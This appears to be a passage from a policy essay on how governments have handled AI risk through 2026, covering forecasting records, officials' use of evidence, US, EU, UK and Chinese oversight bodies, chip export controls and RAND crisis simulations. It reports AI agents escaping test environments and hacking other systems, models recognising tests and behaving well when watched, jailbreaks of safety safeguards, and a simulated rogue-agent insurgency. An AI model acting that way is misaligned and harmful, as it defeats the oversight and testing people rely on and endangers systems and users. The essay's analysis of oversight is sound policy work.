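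In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He had found it with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The forecasting question is technically still open because the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding the prize. But the work was finished about a year after the panel's first forecasts appeared, and an official who had ignored Hassabis for having something to sell would have been further from the truth than Mayland was.

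People known for expecting fast AI progress have forecast it fairly well, though not perfectly. At the start of 2025, 413 people forecast that year's AI progress in a public contest. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st. Two of them, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, had been pessimistic in the debate about warning shots. Each did worst at predicting results on a test of AI research skills, which they overestimated. Another forecaster, writing in Planned Obsolescence, had somewhat overestimated that year's test scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

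An official might therefore give more weight to the people who expected rapid progress on questions about progress. The record is much less useful for judging predictions of disaster. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their worry about extinction were all close to zero, so an official can't use that accuracy to decide which camp to believe about the long run.

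Officials may soon consult AI forecasters as well. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best ones now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best AI systems, but by so little that the difference could easily have been luck. Officials could ask such a system about every clause of a bill with little effort. But most of those questions would be conditional, such as whether a testing rule would make an accident less likely if Congress passed it, and Alexander writes that nobody has yet shown AI can forecast these. A government that used an AI model to judge the risks of AI would also be relying on a product of one of the companies concerned, or on a system built on such a product.

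### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance of extinction by AI. They consider three ways to make such estimates. Insurers can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the records of millions of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable set of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids partly from physics and the sizes of known asteroids, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgment, which they think amounts to putting a number on a feeling.

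Good forecasters also use personal judgment, and often do well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that forecasters' skill shows only over large numbers of similar questions with known answers. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to events whose real chance is one in a million will almost never look wrong, because the events would be unlikely to happen even if 1% were correct. The tournament results support this argument, since participants' accuracy on questions with known answers was unrelated to their views on extinction.

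They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They count a probability that nobody can justify as such a belief.

One reply is that officials have to act on some estimate, even if they never write it down. A government that leaves AI companies alone because the probabilities are unreliable is in effect treating the risk as small, an assumption that is just as hard to justify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody has access to an objective probability but still considers expert estimates important for policy. Saeri and colleagues are more careful and describe their numbers as summaries of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

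The unreliability matters more for expensive policies. If a measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth and costs one hundred-thousandth as much as the catastrophe would, it is worth having as long as the risk is above 0.01%. Almost everyone on the list except LeCun would approve, so an official needn't decide who is right. If the same measure costs 1% as much as the catastrophe, the risk has to be above 10%, and the decision depends on exactly the numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Their argument is therefore strong against expensive restrictions that rest on a single probability, but much weaker against cheap precautions. They prefer policies that make sense under many different estimates of the risk.

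### Acting early or waiting for proof

When experts disagree this much, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Early measures may turn out not to work, but if governments wait for better evidence, it may arrive too late. A simple model shows when each risk should outweigh the other.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A precaution costs 10 units and prevents the harm, which would otherwise cost 100. Acting now costs 10. Waiting a year for conclusive evidence is cheaper if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but if it is real, there is some chance *q* that the disaster comes before the evidence. The average cost of waiting is:

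0.2 × [100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)] = 2 + 18*q*

Waiting is better if *q* is below about 44%. If the disaster would cost 1,000 instead, the average cost of waiting is 2 + 198*q*, and waiting is better only if *q* is below about 4%.

That assumes officials who act now will choose a precaution that works. Suppose they understand the danger so poorly that they have only an even chance of choosing one that works, and can't correct a mistake later. The average loss from acting now is then 110 in the more serious case, and waiting is better unless *q* is above about 55%. So a government's doubts about its own competence can be a good reason to wait, even when the possible harm is enormous. They are a much weaker reason if it can fix a bad first attempt.

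The model also assumes that a year of waiting will settle the question, but it may not if AI models behave well because they recognise when they are being tested. Some measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents, would produce evidence, so officials can act and learn at the same time. IFP recommends starting with measures that cost little or bring other benefits even if the danger never appears. Wilkinson and colleagues expect governments to cooperate internationally only after a crisis, as they did on nuclear safety after Chernobyl. They want governments to draft treaties and give their AI institutes emergency powers beforehand, but this plan works only if someone is still able to use the drafts after the crisis.

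### What officials do with good evidence

The discussion so far concerns evidence that is hard to interpret, but economists have also studied what officials do when the evidence is clear and the policy is easy.

Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 2,150 municipal governments in Brazil (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). In the first, mayors and other officials could give up tickets in a prize draw to learn the results of studies. Many did, and they changed their beliefs when they heard the results. They correctly valued large studies more than small ones.

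The second experiment tested whether research changes what governments do. The researchers invited mayors from a random selection of 1,818 municipalities to a session of less than an hour on the finding that reminder letters make more taxpayers pay on time. More than a year later, they asked the municipalities whether they were sending such letters. Attending the session had raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points, or about a third. That is a large effect for such a short session, and good evidence that some governments fail to adopt useful policies simply because they don't know about them. But most of the attending mayors who would not otherwise have sent letters still didn't send them.

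In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. The cities had tested small changes to letters and other messages, for example to get people to pay a bill or apply for a job. They adopted the change in only 27% of cases, even though they had results for their own residents.

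The strength of the results did little to explain which changes survived. The best predictor was whether the city had been sending some version of the message before the trial. Cities kept the new version 67% of the time when they had, and 12% of the time when the trial had required a new message. Staff who already send a letter every month only have to leave the new wording in place, but someone has to take over sending a new letter after the researchers leave. This was a comparison between different trials rather than an experiment, so the two groups of messages may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

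Officials can also misjudge the evidence they use. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, reports experiments with policymakers, development workers and researchers, many of them at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Participants changed their minds more after good news about a programme than after bad news. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was.

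Officials who ignore a study's margin of error can give its findings too much weight. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 2 percentage points, give or take 2, and a study finds a rise of 8. If the study's margin of error is also 2, the official should give the study and the earlier estimate equal weight and expect a rise of 5. If the margin is 6, the study should get only a tenth of the weight, since 2² / (2² + 6²) = 0.1, and the official should expect 2.6. An official who ignores the margin will expect 5 in both cases.

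### From reminder letters to AI

A letter reminding people to pay their taxes is about as simple as a policy can be. One office can send it, no company loses money from it, it does no harm if it fails, and the city can count who paid within months. The cities in the American study had volunteered to run trials, so they were probably more interested in evidence than most. If they kept only about a quarter of the changes they tested, it would be optimistic to expect a national government to do better with technical analyses of AI risk, which are far harder to act on.

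There are two reasons to be somewhat less pessimistic. First, a better letter brings in only a little extra money, and a busy official can forget about it without anyone noticing. Officials would have much stronger reasons to follow up a finding that a model could help someone attack the electricity grid. Second, adoption rates in these studies depended heavily on things a government can arrange, such as whether someone told the mayors about the findings and whether the cities had a routine that the change could fit into.

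The results on routines may carry over best to AI, because they concern how offices work rather than the wording of a letter. Suppose researchers discover that a certain test misses models that hide their abilities. If a government office already tests every major model, its staff can replace the test in the next round. If no such office exists, somebody has to set up the testing first, as with the new letters. The office would still have to notice if a replacement test was worse than the old one. None of these studies examined that, since they recorded whether governments adopted a change and not how well they carried it out.

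Vivalt and Coville's results are more worrying for AI than for school programmes. A test that finds nothing dangerous in a new model is good news for almost everyone who hears it, including the company, its customers and the officials who would otherwise have to stop the release, but it is very uncertain evidence if the model might have recognised the test. An official with the two habits they found, giving too much weight to good news and too little to uncertainty, would trust such a result too much. The testers could help by reporting how often their test has caught models they had deliberately made dangerous, so that the official sees the margin of error next to the result.

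## How have governments acted on AI risk analyses so far?

By 2026, warnings about advanced AI had reached governments. The United States and Britain had offices that tested new models, the European Union had passed an AI law, and China had its own rules. Their actions are mainly evidence about the steps that follow a warning, in which governments choose a policy, agencies carry it out, and someone corrects the errors.

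### The American testing body

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. The institute had no power over companies, so it depended on their consent. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not provide for publishing results, and other leading developers had not signed similar ones.

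In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name left out "safety", but the testing continued. That summer its testers found an attack that took over OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

CAISI then lost two directors in about three months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (Transformer, July 2026) reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director since then.

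In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. NIST still lists later assessments of three Chinese models, one of them made jointly with Britain's institute, and guidance for developers on handling incidents during training and testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November report by the Associated Press, is therefore slightly too strong in saying that the center has stopped publishing its research.

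Even the assessments of Chinese models have reportedly become shorter. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was specifically supposed to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points. But in a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on this.

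Governments can have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed report on how well a model hacks might help an attacker. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, supported the administration's efforts to protect important computer systems and called the cybersecurity expertise of the National Security Agency (NSA) critical. But in a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, because companies and outside researchers learn from its work.

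In October the White House decided to move three senior CAISI officials closer to the president. An official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI in April. By November, CAISI's staff were answering informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics worry that politics could influence CAISI's findings, while others hope that access to the president will bring it more attention and money. Nobody has reported that anyone changed a finding, but a change would be harder to notice with fewer public reports.

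The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the office's third name.

The office also has a small budget. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan, and says the British institute gets almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Some members of Congress tried to give CAISI more, but a spending ceiling limited the bill to $20 million.

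In 2022 the Pentagon chose one of its offices to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. The office had money for staff, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to an audit that Oliverio (2026) described in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

### Stopping a model without relying on the testers

The American government can stop a leading model quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. The department used a power it already had, as Allison's Model II would predict. Sizov (2026), reporting for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, writes that the department lifted the ban by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans.

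CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days before the ban, and Fall knew what it could do. Yet Transformer attributes the ban to a "war of influence" among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary, a former White House AI adviser and several business leaders. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect. According to the same article, CAISI also had only a marginal role in the decision to delay, and then approve, OpenAI's GPT 5.6.

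That account relies partly on unnamed sources, and the magazine's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a lot of AI safety work. But senators also had trouble working out the government's reasons. In August, a group of them wrote to the administration to ask what process and standards it used to limit access to advanced models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

The ban may have been right, but if officials decided on it without much regard to the tests, it is weak evidence that they would get the next decision right.

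### An order and an accord

On 2 June 2026, shortly before the ban, President Trump signed an executive order on testing models for their hacking ability. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary system in consultation with NIST, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Under the system, developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The NSA director uses a classified test to decide which models the system covers.

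Those six offices had a plan ready within days of the deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). If each office had decided once, independently, with an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of all six agreeing would have been just 26%. The offices were probably more willing than that, or someone senior pushed them. Either way, several departments finished a technical task together and on time.

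It is harder to say whether they did it well, because the White House did not publish the resulting framework. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify for the test. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order came with no new money and that developers could refuse to take part.

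On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a broader accord with Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The commitments are voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

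Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton may let the industry create its own body to set safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

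The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work that ends in mid-February 2027. It asked the president's science council for a report on three kinds of risk (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). One of them is "model control and accountability", which is close to the loss of control that safety researchers worry about.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced these:

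| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

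A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies could hire auditors a month before they have any standards to audit. Because the standards are internal, a company with lax standards might pass its audit more easily than one with strict standards. The deadlines still have some value, because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor.

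### Export controls on AI chips

Export controls on AI chips have been a longer test of whether governments can carry out complicated policies. Their main purpose was to slow China's military and technological progress, but many plans for managing AI risk also depend on controlling chips. The theory is fairly simple. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones, so restricting sales should hold China back. But to put this into practice, officials have to define which chips matter, update the definition as chips change, and catch smugglers.

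The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that reached limits on both calculating speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Officials measured calculating speed by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 scored 624 × 8 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800, and exchanged data at exactly the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. So Nvidia made the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it to China legally.

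The Commerce Department closed this gap a year later by dropping the data limit and tightening the rule in other ways. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored only 2,368 on the department's measure of speed. That measure missed much of what made the chip useful, because the H20 had a lot of fast memory, which made it good at running trained models.

After that the policy itself kept changing:

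| Date | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issued a rule sorting the world's countries into three groups, with limits on chips for most of them |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration required a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | It dropped the three-group rule two days before most companies had to comply |
| August 2025 | It agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue |
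| December 2025 | Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, in return for 25% |

The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the original limit. These reversals were deliberate. Officials who wanted to sell chips argued that China would otherwise build its own industry faster, and they persuaded the rest of the government. But companies and allied governments that had prepared for one version of the rules wasted much of their effort.

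Enforcement was understaffed. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that the Commerce Department had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The center estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. With a range that wide, officials could hardly tell whether a change in the rules had worked.

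Khanna writes in his letter that Chinese models may be only three to six months behind American ones. If so, the controls have gained less time than a plan to restrict dangerous AI to a few careful organizations would probably need. This doesn't prove the controls failed, because the gap might have been smaller without them.

### The European Union's law

The EU has gone furthest towards binding rules for the most powerful models. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, began in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later, in August 2026.

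The strictest duties apply to models that could pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations falls into this category. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

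Other rules, covering AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need to comply. European officials wanted these rules, had passed them into law and had two years to prepare, so the delay is better evidence of limited capacity than anything the US government chose not to attempt.

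The Commission may soon make its first serious use of the new powers. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month, because AI agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

The companies may have a good defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during testing. If a court accepts this defence, the law will not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, and loss of control may begin in those models. European lawmakers wrote the exemption to protect harmless research. They could narrow it, but changing an EU law usually takes a year or more.

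### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute, set up in 2023, is the best example of technical skill inside a government. By mid-2026 it had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. This may understate CAISI's work, because the administration had restricted what CAISI could publish, but the gap in findings is consistent with the difference in staff.

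Part of the institute's influence comes from its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. A finding can therefore reach senior officials without having to pass through many other offices, as information in the American agencies did before 11 September 2001.

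The institute's findings have probably changed some models. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The institute had been giving developers detailed reports on such weaknesses, which probably contributed to the improvement. But the companies were working on their safeguards anyway, and seven hours is not long for a determined attacker.

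The institute has not changed the law. It has no power to stop a release or to demand access to a model, so a developer can release a model despite the institute's findings or stop letting it run tests. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by December 2026 Britain still had none.

Developers outside the arrangement have even less reason to listen. In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In August, according to Khanna, the model got out of a different tester's environment and onto the open internet. The two governments had correctly and publicly identified the danger, but neither could do anything about the model.

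### What can outsiders verify about China?

China has regulated AI services since 2023. Developers of chatbots for the public must register them with the government, which publishes lists of hundreds of approved services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Official guidance published that month names loss of control as a risk, but companies don't have to follow it. In November 2026, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency had promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

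Outsiders can check the registration lists and the labels. They can also test the models, because Chinese companies often let anyone download them. In 2025, CAISI tested models from the company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party claims four times as often as the American ones did.

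CAISI had been told to look for weaknesses in Chinese models, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. Still, the two results together suggest that the weak safeguards against misuse reflect priorities more than ability. The Chinese government evidently can get developers to change how their models behave when it cares enough, as it does about political content.

Outsiders can't easily verify what a company does before it releases a model. The model they download would look much the same whether or not the company had thoroughly tested its strongest models for dangerous aims and reported the results to officials. A Chinese promise of standards for the whole life of an AI system would have to cover the period before release to matter for loss of control. Foreign governments would then need inspections, or at least shared test results, to know whether companies were following the standards.

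### Did the incidents of 2026 work as warning shots?

The warnings in 2026 included both a demonstration of ability and actual harm. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. In the summer, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and CBS News called one incident that Anthropic disclosed the fourth of its kind.

Several things happened afterwards, but some were already on their way:

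| Response | When | Under way before the summer? | Can the government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary American testing system | August | Yes, since the order of 2 June | No |
| Accord with six companies | 29 September | Apparently not | No |
| CAISSI's guidance on incidents in training and testing | Autumn | Unclear | No |
| Three main bills in Congress | By December | Partly, as earlier drafts existed | Only if one becomes law |
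| European investigations | Perhaps December | The powers were, but not the cases | Yes |

If the incidents caused anything, it was most likely the accord. The Associated Press links it to alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, and the companies signed it within about three months of the break-ins. Its subject also fits, because a team that monitors model safety and an auditor who checks the controls are sensible things to ask for if agents are getting out of test environments.

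That is much faster than the response to the pandemic, when a ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research took more than six years. Soares expected governments to do almost nothing after a warning shot, and he was too pessimistic about their speed. But the accord isn't binding, whereas the flawed gain-of-function ban bound anyone who took federal money. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises.

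Evan Hubinger's forecast has been more accurate so far. He expected a warning shot to change the behaviour of AI companies rather than produce new laws, and most of the American response consists of companies agreeing to monitor themselves. But he had in mind companies that already worried about the risk, and the accord also includes some that have shown less concern. Their good behaviour depends partly on how much the White House continues to care.

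By early December, Congress had still passed no law on testing frontier models. CAISSI still had no permanent director, although its job had become more important, and its budget had not grown much in the months after the break-ins. The incidents had made agents' hacking ability obvious and had also revealed their tendency to go beyond their instructions, but the voluntary testing system still measured only the ability. An agent can be good at hacking and still stay where its developers put it, so a test of ability alone would not show which agents will stay.

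The incidents were also mild, so they are a poor guide to what governments would do after something much worse. Nobody reported deaths, and the companies themselves disclosed much of what happened. After a worse incident, a government might pass strict laws in a week, as the United States did with some powers after 11 September, and get many of the details wrong.

### Unable or unwilling?

The United States has no testing law, perhaps because its government is unable to write and enforce one, or perhaps because its leaders don't want one. The forecast depends on which is true, because leaders can change their minds in a day, but an agency may need years to become competent.

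We can tell them apart, at least roughly, by looking at choices with almost no downside. Keeping Burns as director would have been no harder than replacing him, and publishing a finished report has almost no downside apart from the security risk. An early version of the June order gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the final version gave it 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the text. He told journalists that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Newsday reported. The order he signed says that nothing in its section on testing permits a mandatory licence.

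The administration generally made a deliberate choice to rely on voluntary promises instead of regulation. Someone who doubts the AI risk analyses could defend that choice, because a bad licensing law might slow useful products and do little for safety. But the administration was not consistent, since it banned two models within weeks of signing the order.

This limits what we can learn about competence from the American record. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a government could run a good testing system. If the government isn't trying to build a mandatory system, there won't be one whether or not it could run one well, so the lack of one leaves the estimate at 50%.

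Cases where officials were trying to act are more informative. They designed a voluntary testing system in about 60 days and forced a company to withdraw two models in the space of a month. They did much worse at filling seven empty posts at the Pentagon, putting enough inspectors in Southeast Asia, and finishing technical standards on time in Europe. Senior people could do the first two quickly with powers they already had. The other three needed specialists to stay in their jobs and work carefully for years. A mandatory test of AI models would need some quick action by senior people, but mostly long, careful work by specialists.

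A government that lacks the will to act on AI risk eventually loses the capacity to do so as well. CAISI has had one director removed after four days and another leave after three months, and its reports have gone unpublished. This gives skilled testers good reasons to work for an AI company instead. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that a frightening event might suddenly make politicians want a much stronger CAISI. Congress could approve the money in a few weeks, but CAISI would then have to find people who knew how to test dangerous models while every AI company was looking for them too.

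## What have officials done in simulated AI crises?

Researchers have used table-top exercises to find out how officials would behave in a crisis much worse than the incidents of 2026. These are discussion games in which participants play decision-makers responding to an invented crisis. RAND, the research organisation that published Komer's study of Vietnam, has the largest series. Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 sessions using nine scenarios in 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. RAND has published results for only some of these sessions.

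### The "Day After" method

In a typical American session, 10 to 16 people meet for two hours without preparation. They usually play the committee of department heads that advises the president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss what to do and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. At the end, they review their first decisions, and some groups discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

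Notetakers record which judgments the advice depended on, what capabilities the players wanted, and which plans they wished someone had written. RAND's researchers chose this approach because they expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, not through laws passed in advance. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

Several of RAND's reports are about security crises, while *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws together 26 games about economic disruption.

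### An attack with no known culprit

The scenario closest to loss of control is Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the opening cyberattack, which hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

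In the first turn, the players' advice depended mostly on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | What players wanted to do | China's part |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and get ahead of any Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Necessary partner |

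The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that players think there is a 50% chance that China was responsible, 30% that an AI agent was and 20% that terrorists were, and that each response works only against the right culprit. Acting on the best guess would then work half the time. Waiting for investigators who could name the culprit with 80% accuracy would raise that to 80%. But if the wait halved the chance that any response would work, the figure would fall to 40%, which is worse than guessing immediately.

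Players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as better protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. When they did not know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

The groups had trouble finding ways to carry out their advice. All four wanted to shut down dangerous machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they did not know which systems to choose or whether the government could do it. For lack of anything better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted to attack the rogue agent, with ideas ranging from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agent had probably compromised the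 communications that any large response would need.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

The players said the United States had neither a plan for such an attack nor the means to carry one out. Smith and colleagues counted only 17 current or former officials among the 50 players, and one session had a single official among its 12 players. An analyst at a think tank might not know about a secret plan. But all 11 players in the fourth session were current or former officials, and they also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown.

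### Two claims about AGI

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which nobody attacks anyone. Players first hear from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

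Players had to judge whether the technical claims were true and what would follow if they were. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Some definitions require only that a system match people at every intellectual task, and an official using one of these might expect years of gradual change. Others require that the system can rapidly become far more capable than people, which might lead an official to expect to have only weeks.

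Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to take aggressive actions that would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Bypassing them would remove many of the clearances that slow a plan down, as well as some of the people who might notice that the company's claim was false.

They also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those more worried about safety would give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. James Miller and Anna Salamon disagreed similarly in 2013 about whether governments would race to build something that might kill the winner too.

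Many players wanted to help AI companies with investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. If the company's system was as powerful as the company claimed and also unsafe, this help could increase the danger.

### A virus designed with AI

The largest published series of security simulations had 119 participants in ten sessions, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus made with the help of AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons.

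*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI had changed biological threats completely or had only made existing ones stronger. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. If AI mainly helps a few skilled groups, intelligence agencies can watch them, but if it lets thousands of untrained people make a virus, there are too many to watch, and restricting the models looks more attractive. Players also had to decide which acts would justify retaliation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

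The capability they ranked highest was better biological surveillance, to detect outbreaks early. This is a sensible choice because it would help no matter who was right about AI, and it also works on natural viruses. But it helps only after people are infected, and a government with an excellent warning system might still not know whether to restrict the AI model that helped design the virus.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) held a separate exercise on AI and biology for senior international leaders at the 2025 Munich Security Conference. In its report on the exercise, NTI (2025) argues that the Biological Weapons Convention, the main treaty on such weapons, lacks the necessary capabilities and cannot adapt quickly enough.

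### Cabinets in Germany, the Netherlands and France

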